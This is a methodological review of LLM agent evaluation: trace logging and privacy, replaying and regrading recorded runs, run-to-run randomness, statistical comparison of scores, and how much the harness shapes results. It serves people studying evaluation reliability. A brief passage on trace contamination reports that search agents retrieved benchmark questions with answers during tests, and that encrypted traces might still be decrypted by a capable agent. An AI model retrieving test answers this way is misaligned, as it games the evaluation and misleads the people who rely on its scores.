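Text is cheap to store. At roughly four bytes per token, the leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens take up about 10 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store compared with the $40,000 spent on the runs. Screenshots and copies of files take more space. Many traces also waste space because the harness sends the whole conversation with each request and a simple logger saves it every time. If each of 30 turns adds 1,000 tokens, such a logger saves 465,000 tokens for a conversation of 30,000. The harness can instead save each message once and list which messages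 it sent in each request. If it shortens or summarises the conversation, it also has to save the new version.

Privacy is a bigger problem when agents work with real emails or customer records. InstructorPHP's *Agent eval trace policies*, the documentation of a software library, describes a cautious default that stores only hashes, sizes and outlines of the tool arguments and responses unless the evaluator chooses to save the full text. Hashes can show that two responses were identical, but not whether the agent misread them. An evaluator can keep the full traces in a restricted store and publish a redacted copy. A benchmark with invented customers usually needs no redaction.

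Some providers withhold the model's reasoning and return only a summary or a token count. The trace should record that the reasoning is missing, so that a reader does not mistake a long period of hidden reasoning for a slow server. The reasoning settings can also be opaque. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its "low", "medium" and "high" reasoning levels allow, while the software they used set "high" to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models. Even when a provider returns the reasoning, the logging software may discard it. InstructorPHP's *Eval Traces and Artifacts* explains that the library omits reasoning and raw provider responses from saved files by default, which would make a parser failure much harder to diagnose.

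Published traces can also spoil the benchmark. They contain the test questions and often correct solutions, which may end up in the training data of later models. Agents can find them during a test as well. Scale Labs reports that search agents retrieved benchmark questions with their answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website, which now covers 26,597 runs, encrypts its traces to block automated scrapers. It also provides a decryption script, so a person can still read the traces, and a capable agent searching for answers might be able to as well. Evaluators can protect traces better by sharing them only on request or by withholding them until the benchmark is no longer in use. But withholding them prevents outsiders from checking the scores while people still rely on those scores.

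## What can be learned by replaying a recorded run?

A replay re-executes or reuses part of a recorded run. It costs less than a new run and holds part of the original fixed, so an evaluator can change one thing and look at the effect. Researchers use the word for four different operations:

| Operation | Taken from the record | Runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Grading again | Everything the agent did and received | The grader |
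| Re-executing actions | The agent's tool calls | The tools and their environment |
| Serving recorded responses | Model and tool responses | The code around them |
| Continuing live | Everything up to a chosen point | The model and tools after that point |

Suppose the flight agent read the fare rules of F1 and F3 and booked F3. Regrading the run shows whether it would still fail under a corrected grader. Re-executing the calls on a restored database shows whether they lead to the same booking. Serving recorded responses can test whether a new check in the harness would have blocked the booking. But the evaluator has to let the model continue live to find out whether the agent would have chosen F2 after a reminder to read F2's rules.

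Any replay that executes tools needs a simulated or restored environment, so that it does not repeat real bookings.

### Grading a saved run again

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored the same saved benchmark outputs under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate was 34.2 per cent under one definition of passing and 13.3 per cent under another. On *τ-bench*, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher depended on the grader. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. This exposed 345 saved code changes that had wrongly been marked as passing, and altered 18 of 44 rankings on one version of the benchmark and 11 of 45 on another. SIM@k also regrades saved runs, by cutting them off at a lower limit.

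Some graders need the final database. If the trace does not contain it, the evaluator has to rebuild it by re-executing the agent's calls. Liu (2026) did this in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* for a general-purpose agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The agent often ended its *τ-bench* conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, and the leaderboard stored those runs as failures. The grader had scored only 51 per cent of the general-purpose agent's runs, compared with 98 per cent for an agent built for the benchmark.

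After Liu graded the rest, the general agent's accuracy on the 41 tasks that involve the database rose from 30 to 43 per cent, and its 13-point deficit disappeared. Most of the gain came from read-only tasks, which the benchmark marks as passed as long as the database is unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 per cent.

The saved action lists were also contaminated with calls from the reference solution. The grader had run that solution through the same function as the agent to work out the correct final state, which added those calls to the agent's list in 68 per cent of 2,334 records. Re-executing such a list therefore also runs part of the reference solution.

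Regrading can introduce new errors too. When newer software regraded four saved files from *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*, it rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings but still produced scores. It is safer to reject a regrade if too many calls return results that differ from the recorded ones.

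### What counts as a successful replay

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes five levels at which two runs can match. Applied to the flight task, each level can miss a difference:

| What has to match | A difference it can miss |
|---|---|
| Final decision | One agent booked F2 without reading any fare rules |
| Set of tools used | One agent searched three times |
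| Sequence of tools | One agent read the rules for F3 instead of F1 |
| Sequence and arguments | The price of F2 had changed |
| Sequence, arguments and results | The databases differ in a record that no call has read |

How much repeated runs agree depends heavily on whether one compares their decisions, the tools they used or the order of their calls. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data errors three times each. All three runs reached the same decision on 84 per cent of the cases, used the same set of tools on 56 per cent and called them in the same sequence on 26 per cent. In one case, all three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool for escalating it to a person. Some of the agreement on decisions may be artificial, because the harness entered a default decision whenever it could not parse the model's own.

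On three cases in a compliance task, GPT-OSS 20B used the same sequence of tools in every run but reached different decisions. Matching tool sequences therefore don't show that two runs reached the same decision.

These experiments reran the agent from the start, so the model could choose new calls. A replay with fixed calls should match the recorded run more closely. A replay used for regrading only needs to reproduce everything the grader reads. If a live model will continue the run, the replay also needs to reproduce the text of the earlier responses, because the model reads it.

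### Re-executing 71 failed runs

AppWorld is a simulation of everyday apps, such as a phone, Spotify and Gmail, that agents operate by writing code. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147 GPT-4o runs, without calling the model. They replayed each run twice under its declared settings, including the random seed, and twice while also resetting the random-number generator to that seed before every interaction.

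An exact replay had to reproduce all the printed output, the database changes byte for byte, and the grader's verdict and test counts, both times. The researchers also counted how many runs met looser requirements:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
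| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The final state of one run is unknown because it never finished within the time limits.

Most of the 26-run gap in the top row came from harmless differences in printed text. AppWorld chooses the expiry time of a login token at random, so under the declared settings 25 runs printed something different from the record. When the researchers executed the remaining code anyway, 24 of the 25 reached the recorded database and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished.

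The remaining gap of four runs reflects real differences in the rows of the phone database, including password-reset codes, even though the output and the verdict matched. The grader wasn't necessarily wrong, because it checks only what the task requires.

Under the declared settings, the strict check also rejected all 20 runs that used several apps, although 18 of them replayed exactly with the resets. A study of agent failures that kept only exact replays could therefore have lost every multi-app run. However, ignoring text differences is safe only while the actions stay fixed, because a live model might respond to the changed text. The resets are not a faithful restoration either, because nobody knows how the original software managed its random numbers.

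### When the outputs match but the state does not

Two replays can produce the same output and stored data and still behave differently afterwards. Liu and Lu found an example in a run with 65 interactions. Two replay methods reproduced the run's output, database and verdict but left the random-number generator in different states. When the researchers then added the same request for a password-reset code to both replays, the responses were identical, but AppWorld stored different codes. The difference disappeared when they gave both generators the same seed just before the request.

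This difference was harmless because either code would have worked, but another difference in the same run was not. The run included 20 logins, which produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings but the same token every time with the resets. In both replays, the researchers logged out with the latest token and then used the first one. Under the declared settings, the first token still worked and added a playlist. With the resets, AppWorld rejected it because logging out had cancelled that same token. AppWorld keeps the list of cancelled tokens in memory, so comparing databases can't reveal this difference.

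Both examples come from a single run of an old version of AppWorld, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Liu and Lu found no differences in a similar check of 12 runs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured the effect of hidden randomness in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They took snapshots of 24 intermediate states and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

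The snapshots did not include the current position in the random number sequence, so the restored tools failed at different moments. Saving and restoring that position made all 24 match. Comparing final grades would not have revealed the problem, because the grade was the same in every case. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed it either, so at least one comparison has to be with the original run.

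Some of the state missing from a replay dates from before the run. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, reproduced 65 of 80 recorded error states by repeating the agent's actions. A main reason the other 15 were not reproduced was state left over from earlier tasks, such as the order of recently used apps.

### Serving recorded responses to changed code

Developers often want to know whether a change to the harness would have prevented a failure. They can run the new code and give it the old model and tool responses. To make this possible, the recorder saves the request and response at each boundary, meaning each point where the code calls a model or a tool. A strict replay then works like this:

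```
at boundary number i, with a new request:
    if i is at or after the chosen cut point:
        return live_call(request)
    if hash(request) != hash(record[i].request):
        stop("first divergence at boundary", i)
    return record[i].response
```

The replay stops at a mismatch because the saved response belongs to a different request. If the new code requests the fare rules for F2 and the record contains those for F3, returning the saved text would produce a run that could never have happened.

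*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that builds its whole state from a log of events. It stores each model response under a hash of the full request, including the messages, model name, tool definitions and output format. In strict mode, the software reruns the agent's code, compares each new event with the log and reports an error at the first difference. In permissive mode, it sends any request without a saved response to the live model. A developer can also branch a 200-step run at step 150 and pay only for the steps after that. Nakajima demonstrates the system on an example with 671 events and 103 model calls, all served from saved responses, but doesn't test whether it improves agents' performance.

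*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a testing tool that finds saved responses by function name and call order, so the third call to a function receives the third saved response. The replay stops if the number of calls changes, but this check does not detect a changed request or a different order of calls to different functions. Finding responses only by a hash of the request can return an outdated response, because the hash omits the state of the environment. SymTrace, built to study groups of cooperating agents (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Repair or Resample?*), avoids both problems by checking the position and content of each request.

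Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test reused the first model response from the record and ran the tool live with the code being tested. In all six incidents, the original code failed the test, while the corrected code and a harmless edit both passed. When the test also reused the tool's recorded response, all three versions failed because that response always contained the unsafe result.

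The researchers then introduced 192 small faults into the corrected tools. Chronicle's tests caught 51 of them, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 had no effect when the tools ran on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it finds most faults in real agents. The researchers wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, and simulated the model calls with fixed responses. Because the responses were fixed, the 20 identical full replays they report don't show how a hosted model would behave. Recorded responses are also of little use for testing a new prompt with a real model, because the first changed request has no saved response.

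### Continuing with another model

Some systems divide an agent's steps between a cheap model and an expensive one. One way to evaluate such a system without running it is to look up what each model did in its own saved runs. This assumes that the rest of a run would have been the same if another model had taken over partway through.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption with two Qwen3 models, of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After each complete run, the harness went back to the points 30 and 70 per cent of the way through. At each point it started a new container, re-executed the earlier commands, and had either the same model or the other one continue from the recorded conversation. The same-model continuations are controls that show how much a run changes without a switch.

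Gonuguntla compared the actions after each switch with those in the original run. Edit distance ranges from 0, for identical sequences, to 1, for sequences with nothing in common. The matching share is the proportion of the original run's remaining actions that came before the first difference.

| Original model | Point of switch | Edit distance, same model | Edit distance, other model | Matching share, same model | Matching share, other model |
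|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| 4B | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| 14B | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| 14B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77 per cent of cases. In the controls, this happened in 35 per cent for the 4B model and 6 per cent for the 14B model. Once an action differs, the saved responses after it no longer match the run.

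An imperfect reconstruction of the environment could also have caused differences, so the harness compared each re-executed command's return code, which shows whether the command succeeded, with the recorded one. The codes matched for 99.99 per cent of 11,702 commands, and in 707 of 708 reconstructions every code matched. This check is coarse because two commands can both succeed but print different results.

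*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter replay check on the same benchmark. It compared the state of the files and each command's output, after masking details such as timestamps, and only 70 of 94 runs replayed successfully. The stricter check may not explain the whole difference in replay success, because the paper re-executed whole runs, which gave more opportunities for a mismatch. The controls in *The Replay Gap* are therefore better evidence than the return codes that switching models caused the extra divergence.

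Gonuguntla also used the new model's own saved run on the same task to predict the result of each switch. The predictions were right in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, but only because almost every run failed. They missed all three switches that led to a solution and included two successes that did not happen, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate.

Five cases are too few to estimate how often such predictions fail. The models solved 0 to 3 per cent of the tasks in the original runs, and each set of runs covered 30 tasks. Both models were also quantized (their weights were stored at reduced precision) to fit on one graphics card. The 4B model diverged from its own record in more than 90 per cent of the controls, even at a temperature of zero. The study provides strong evidence that one model's log does not describe what another would do next, but it doesn't show that evaluations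 based on logs rank systems wrongly. Showing that would require models that solve more of the tasks.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

If an agent succeeds after someone corrects one of its actions, the correction may have helped, or the agent may have been luckier the second time. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, separate these explanations with a placebo, which repeats the agent's original action and lets it continue. The effect of a correction is

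effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The researchers estimated each success rate from five live continuations of a recorded run, after checking that every earlier observation matched the record byte for byte. On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models proposed corrections that raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points. The placebo rate was low by design because the researchers had kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered on its own.

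Shen and colleagues used continuations to find where an agent lost its chance of success. They restarted the agent from many points in 47 failed runs and estimated its probability of success at each point. They also had four language models read the traces and identify the first mistake in each. Of the 162 steps the models chose, 107 showed no measured drop in the probability of success, and only 7 matched the step with the largest drop. A mistake that looks serious in a trace may be one the agent would usually have recovered from.

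This method takes a lot of computation, with an average of 331 continuations per failed run. It also leaves out runs that can't be reconstructed. Its results apply only to the agent that continues the run, since a stronger agent might recover from a later point.

### Which questions can a trace answer?

A saved trace is enough when the answer requires no new decision from the model and no new response from a tool.

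| Question | Is the trace enough? | What the evaluator needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Would the run pass under a different grading rule? | Yes, if it contains everything the new grader reads | The agent's calls, re-executed in a restored environment |
| Would the run have passed with a lower call limit? | Yes, if the agent would not have changed its actions | New runs at that limit |
| Would the run have passed with a higher limit? | No, if the original limit ended it | A live continuation or new runs |
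| Would a new check in the harness have blocked this action? | Yes, with the recorded responses | A live tool if the new code makes a different call |
| Do the recorded actions still produce the same state? | No | Re-execution and a comparison with the original state |
| Would the agent have succeeded after a correction? | No | Live continuations with and without the correction |
| Which step cost the agent its chance of success? | No | Repeated continuations from before and after each suspected step |
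| What would another model have done from this point? | No | Live continuations with that model, and controls with the original one |
| How often does this configuration solve the task? | No, one trace shows one outcome | Reruns from a clean state |

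## When can two reported scores be compared?

Two papers can report different scores for the same configuration because every agent run is partly random. Evaluators need to know how large this variation is before they attribute a difference in scores to the model, the harness or the limits.

### The same settings, run again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 configurations (three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings) and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest, and a paper based on a single run of the benchmark could have reported any of the ten.

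Half of the configurations used a temperature of zero, but their scores still varied because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,001. A model server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

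Setting the temperature to zero delays the first difference between runs but doesn't prevent it. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, first differed at a median of token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at zero. In one pair of runs at zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then worded its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. The small Qwen3 model in *The Replay Gap* also diverged from its own record at temperature zero.

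Setting the temperature to zero can also lower the score. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 per cent at its usual temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero. If two papers report its score at different temperatures, the scores are for different configurations.

### How large does a difference have to be?

If an agent solves a share p of N tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of the problems of interest, the standard error of its score is

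SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

A score of 70 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.0 points. If two papers each tested an agent at this level on separate samples of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 2.9 points. A gap of less than 5.7 points would not be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

When both agents attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise, because hard tasks lower both scores together. Suppose agent A solves 350 of the 500 tasks and agent B solves 335:

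| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 310 | 40 |
| A fails | 25 | 125 |

Only the 65 tasks on which the agents disagree help to separate them. The standard error of the 3-point difference falls from 2.9 points to 1.6. McNemar's test, a standard test for such tables, gives the probability that 65 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25. This is about 8 per cent, so A's lead is still uncertain. Authors can let others make this comparison by publishing the result for each task as well as the average.

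Running every task ten times does not turn 500 tasks into 5,000. With K runs of each task, the standard error is

SE = √((V_tasks + V_runs / K) / N)

V_tasks is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the agent that scored 70 per cent has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points, the figure Bjarnason and colleagues found in one harness for Devstral-2, the strongest model they tested. Running each task ten times then reduces the standard error from 2.0 to 1.8 points. An evaluator who treats the 5,000 results as independent would report 0.6 points and greatly overstate the precision.

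*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. In this example it is about 0.71. A lower value would mean that luck in individual runs mattered more and repeating them would help more.

The number of runs needed also depends on the claim. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. These figures are based on the variation between runs on the same 500 bugs. That many runs are enough to claim that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but a claim about fixing bugs in general also requires enough different bugs.

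### The same tasks in another harness

UniACE, the common harness that Zhu and colleagues built, replaces each benchmark's own prompts, tool-call format and stopping rules but keeps its tasks and success criteria. The researchers compared their results with the scores that the benchmarks had originally reported:

| Tasks | Model | Original score | Score in UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-bench* retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
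| *τ-bench* retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| *τ-bench* airline | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 44.0% |
| *τ-bench* airline | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 38.0% |
| AgentBench database | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench database | Llama 2 70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| *τ²-bench* retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| *τ²-bench* retail | GPT-4.1 mini | 61.4% | 40.4% |

GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 41 points on the retail tasks in the original harness and trailed it by 27 points in UniACE. This swing is too large to be chance, since the gap in UniACE has a standard error of only about 6 points on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. After reading some of the traces, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo more often wrote short calls that the harness could execute directly, while GPT-4o's longer responses delayed its calls or broke the format.

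This reversal is good evidence that the two sets of scores are not interchangeable, but weak evidence about the models themselves. In UniACE, GPT-3.5 Turbo also beat Gemini 3 Flash (24.4 per cent), Qwen3-235B (31.3) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (41.7) on the retail tasks. All three are much newer and more capable, so UniACE's version of these tasks may penalise something that has little to do with customer service. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o stayed ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

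Nor does the comparison show which part of the harness caused the change, because several parts changed together. The researchers illustrate this with one web-search question, which they gave to Gemini 2.5 Flash in both harnesses with the same search tools. In the original harness, it stopped after three of its 20 steps and replied that it did not know. In UniACE, it found the answer in five steps, or in eight when the search results came without text extracts. The two harnesses differed in at least four ways:

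- UniACE's prompt was about 120 lines long and included a worked example of a search with several steps. The original prompt had three sentences on the format of the answer.
- UniACE kept errors separate from successful results and told the model to try another approach after a failure.
- The original prompt supplied the exact words for giving up.
- The original harness accepted any plain text as a final answer, while UniACE required a call to a special tool.

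Zhu and colleagues did not make the separate runs needed to test each of these. The original scores came from earlier publications, so the versions of the hosted models may also have changed.

Reported step counts can also exceed the stated limit. UniACE limits each agent to 20 steps but reports the total for all agents in a run. In the telecom tasks of *τ²-bench*, where DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 steps, the simulated customer counts as a second agent, so a run can reach 40. But GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 27.0 steps in AgentBench's card game, which has only one agent, so either the limit or the count must have worked differently there. Anyone who wants to match UniACE's budget would have to find out which.

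### The case for disclosing the harness

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that scores on long tasks can't validly be used to compare models unless the harness is known. They also claim that, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score at least as much as the model does. The published results they cite include gaps of at least 34 points between two harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

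To separate the influences, they divide the variance of scores over a grid of models and harnesses into three parts:

Var(score) = Var(model averages) + Var(harness averages) + interaction

The interaction between model and harness is the part of a score that the model's average and the harness's average don't explain. It is large when a harness helps some models much more than others, and in that case the ranking of models can change with the harness.

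The study then tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness did not retry after tool failures or compress the conversation. The improved harness did both, and had shorter tool descriptions and clearer error messages. The full harness also checked the agent's work at each step and could restore an earlier state.

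| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

By the formula, the harness accounts for roughly 88 per cent of the variance in these nine scores, the model for 3 per cent, and their interaction, which also includes the noise, for 9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that the variance between harnesses for a fixed model was on average 7.8 times the variance between models in a fixed harness.

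The ratio of 7.8 depends largely on the choice of models and harnesses. The researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and included one minimal harness that lacked common features by design. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3. The researchers do not claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere.

They also count six reversals among nine comparisons of two models in two harnesses. Three depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 task attempts. The two runs of each model and harness never differed by more than one point, although the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found would typically produce differences of several points on 100 tasks. This agreement may be luck, so it is a poor reason to trust the small gaps.

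Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. An evaluator can run every model in one fixed harness, which gives a clear ranking for that harness, or cross at least two models with at least two harnesses and report how much the scores and ranking change between harnesses. Both designs require a description of each harness's tools, limits, retries and context handling. A crossed design need not be expensive, as the whole grid of 1,800 runs cost about $216. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used a larger grid of seven models and three harnesses to study how agents fail on Terminal-Bench.

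### Evidence that the model matters more

The most direct challenge to comparing reported scores is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Without such repeats, an evaluator can't tell the effect of a new harness from ordinary variation between runs.

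On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they compared pairs of runs that differed in nothing, in the harness or in the model:

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) | Overlap in the files edited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| Harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

An overlap of 1 means both runs edited exactly the same files. By both measures, changing the harness made about as much difference as rerunning the same harness.

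Four of the models also attempted 447 easier tasks from the same benchmark. Averaged over these models, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The difference was this small even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

Some pairs of model and harness did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. OpenCode did not let the model continue a response that had reached the completion cap, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With a higher cap, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 in 146 runs, though this could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than 2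 points on the others.

One of their comparisons shows that a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that a researcher with only that run could have published as a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

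Other evidence also points to the model as a source of score differences. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analyses the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, finds that stronger generations of models often raise success rates by more than 10 per cent, and concludes that the harness alone does not explain the scores. It also finds that gaps between harnesses are much larger than the standard errors. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark cited by Liu and Han, scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared.

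The two main studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared similar models and added important features to a bare harness. Liu and Han compared finished products whose models solved about 11 to 37 of the 45 hardest tasks, so their results don't test the claim about closely matched models. A harness that lacks something a model needs can lower its score by many points, but changing from one mature harness to another often makes little difference to the success rate. The evaluator can't know in advance which case applies, and so still has to report the harness next to the score.

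The same model can cost more to run in one harness than in another, even when its success rate is similar in both. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses were within 10 per cent of each other in cost per attempt.

### Can one harness be fair to every model?

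A common objection to a fixed harness is that it favours the models that suit it. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues, who used two harnesses, contain a strong example. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in one of them, R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote the other, nano-agent, themselves, so no model had trained in it.

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
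| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 leads by 32 points in nano-agent and by half a point in R2E-Gym. Each figure is based on ten runs, so noise does not explain the difference between the two leads. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would conclude that the models are equally good.

A simple harness can also favor some models over others. Mini-SWE-agent does not shorten long conversations, and in one run of Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hardest tasks, 11 attempts overflowed the model's context window. A model that writes less would not have overflowed it. The effect on the score was probably small, because most of these attempts were on tasks that also failed with the other harnesses.

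The opposite approach is to test each model in its developer's own harness. This shows a buyer which product works best, but not whether the model or the harness is responsible for the result. A developer's own harness may also give its model only a small advantage. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

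Zhang and colleagues reply that a ranking from a fixed harness is valid for that harness, and that nobody should present it as a general ranking of models. This is a sound answer for evaluators who word their conclusions carefully, but leaderboard readers rarely add the qualification. A good compromise is to test the top few models in a second, quite different harness. If the order holds, the objection is much weaker. If it changes, as it nearly did for Devstral-2, the evaluator should publish both rankings.

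Even with a common harness, evaluators still have to match the resource and time limits, which changed scores on Terminal-Bench.

### Cost control and common protocols

Researchers were calling for matched conditions before these studies. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that accuracy alone can't show progress, because an agent can often raise its accuracy just by trying again. To test this, they compared three published agents with much simpler strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. The published agents used elaborate methods to debug their code or reflect on their mistakes. One of the simpler strategies called GPT-4 up to five times until its code passed the example tests, raising the temperature slightly each time.

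The simple strategy was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50 per cent more, and the third cost over 50 times more. The earlier papers had credited their gains to planning and reflection without checking whether plain repetition would do as well. This result shows why a comparison needs either equal budgets or a report of what each agent spent. HumanEval problems are short, so such methods may still be useful on harder tasks, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

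They also separated two purposes that papers often mix. A company choosing a product needs the current price in dollars, while a researcher studying models needs a measure that doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices, such as the amount of computation. For agents, publishing token counts serves both purposes, because readers can apply new prices to them later.

Finally, they found widespread problems in how researchers had run HumanEval and WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and called for standard evaluation practices. Some of this has since happened. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard records costs and uses the same software to run very different agents. SWE-bench Pro has a standard harness, and according to Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. UniACE records tokens, steps and time for every run.

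Repeated runs and matched comparisons are still less common. Liu and Han found that earlier studies of whole harnesses had run each combination only once or twice. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, compares its results with official Terminal-Bench scores because rerunning every model was not feasible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench in its developer's own agent at maximum reasoning effort, and 50.0 per cent on TerminalWorld in the Terminus-2 harness at the default effort. Claude Opus 4.7, which used Terminus-2 both times, fell only from 69.4 to 62.5 per cent. DeepSeek's larger drop could come from the new tasks, the new harness or the lower effort, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

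### A worked example with two papers

Suppose two papers test agents on the same 500 travel-booking tasks, with the same harness code, grader and rule for counting calls. Neither tells the agent its limit, and neither gives credit to a run that the harness cuts off. Their other settings differ:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A | B |
| Call limit | 10 | 30 |
| Run without a gradable answer | Counts as a failure | Gets one rerun |
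| Tools | Live travel websites | Frozen cache, with an error on a miss |
| Reported score | 70.0% | 74.0% |

Paper 1 also reports that A beats an older model, C, which scored 52.0 per cent. This claim is sound because both models had the same settings and ran on each task at nearly the same time, and the 18-point gap is far larger than the noise. A higher limit would not reverse the result. Only 7 per cent of C's runs reached the limit and failed, so C would score at most 59 per cent.

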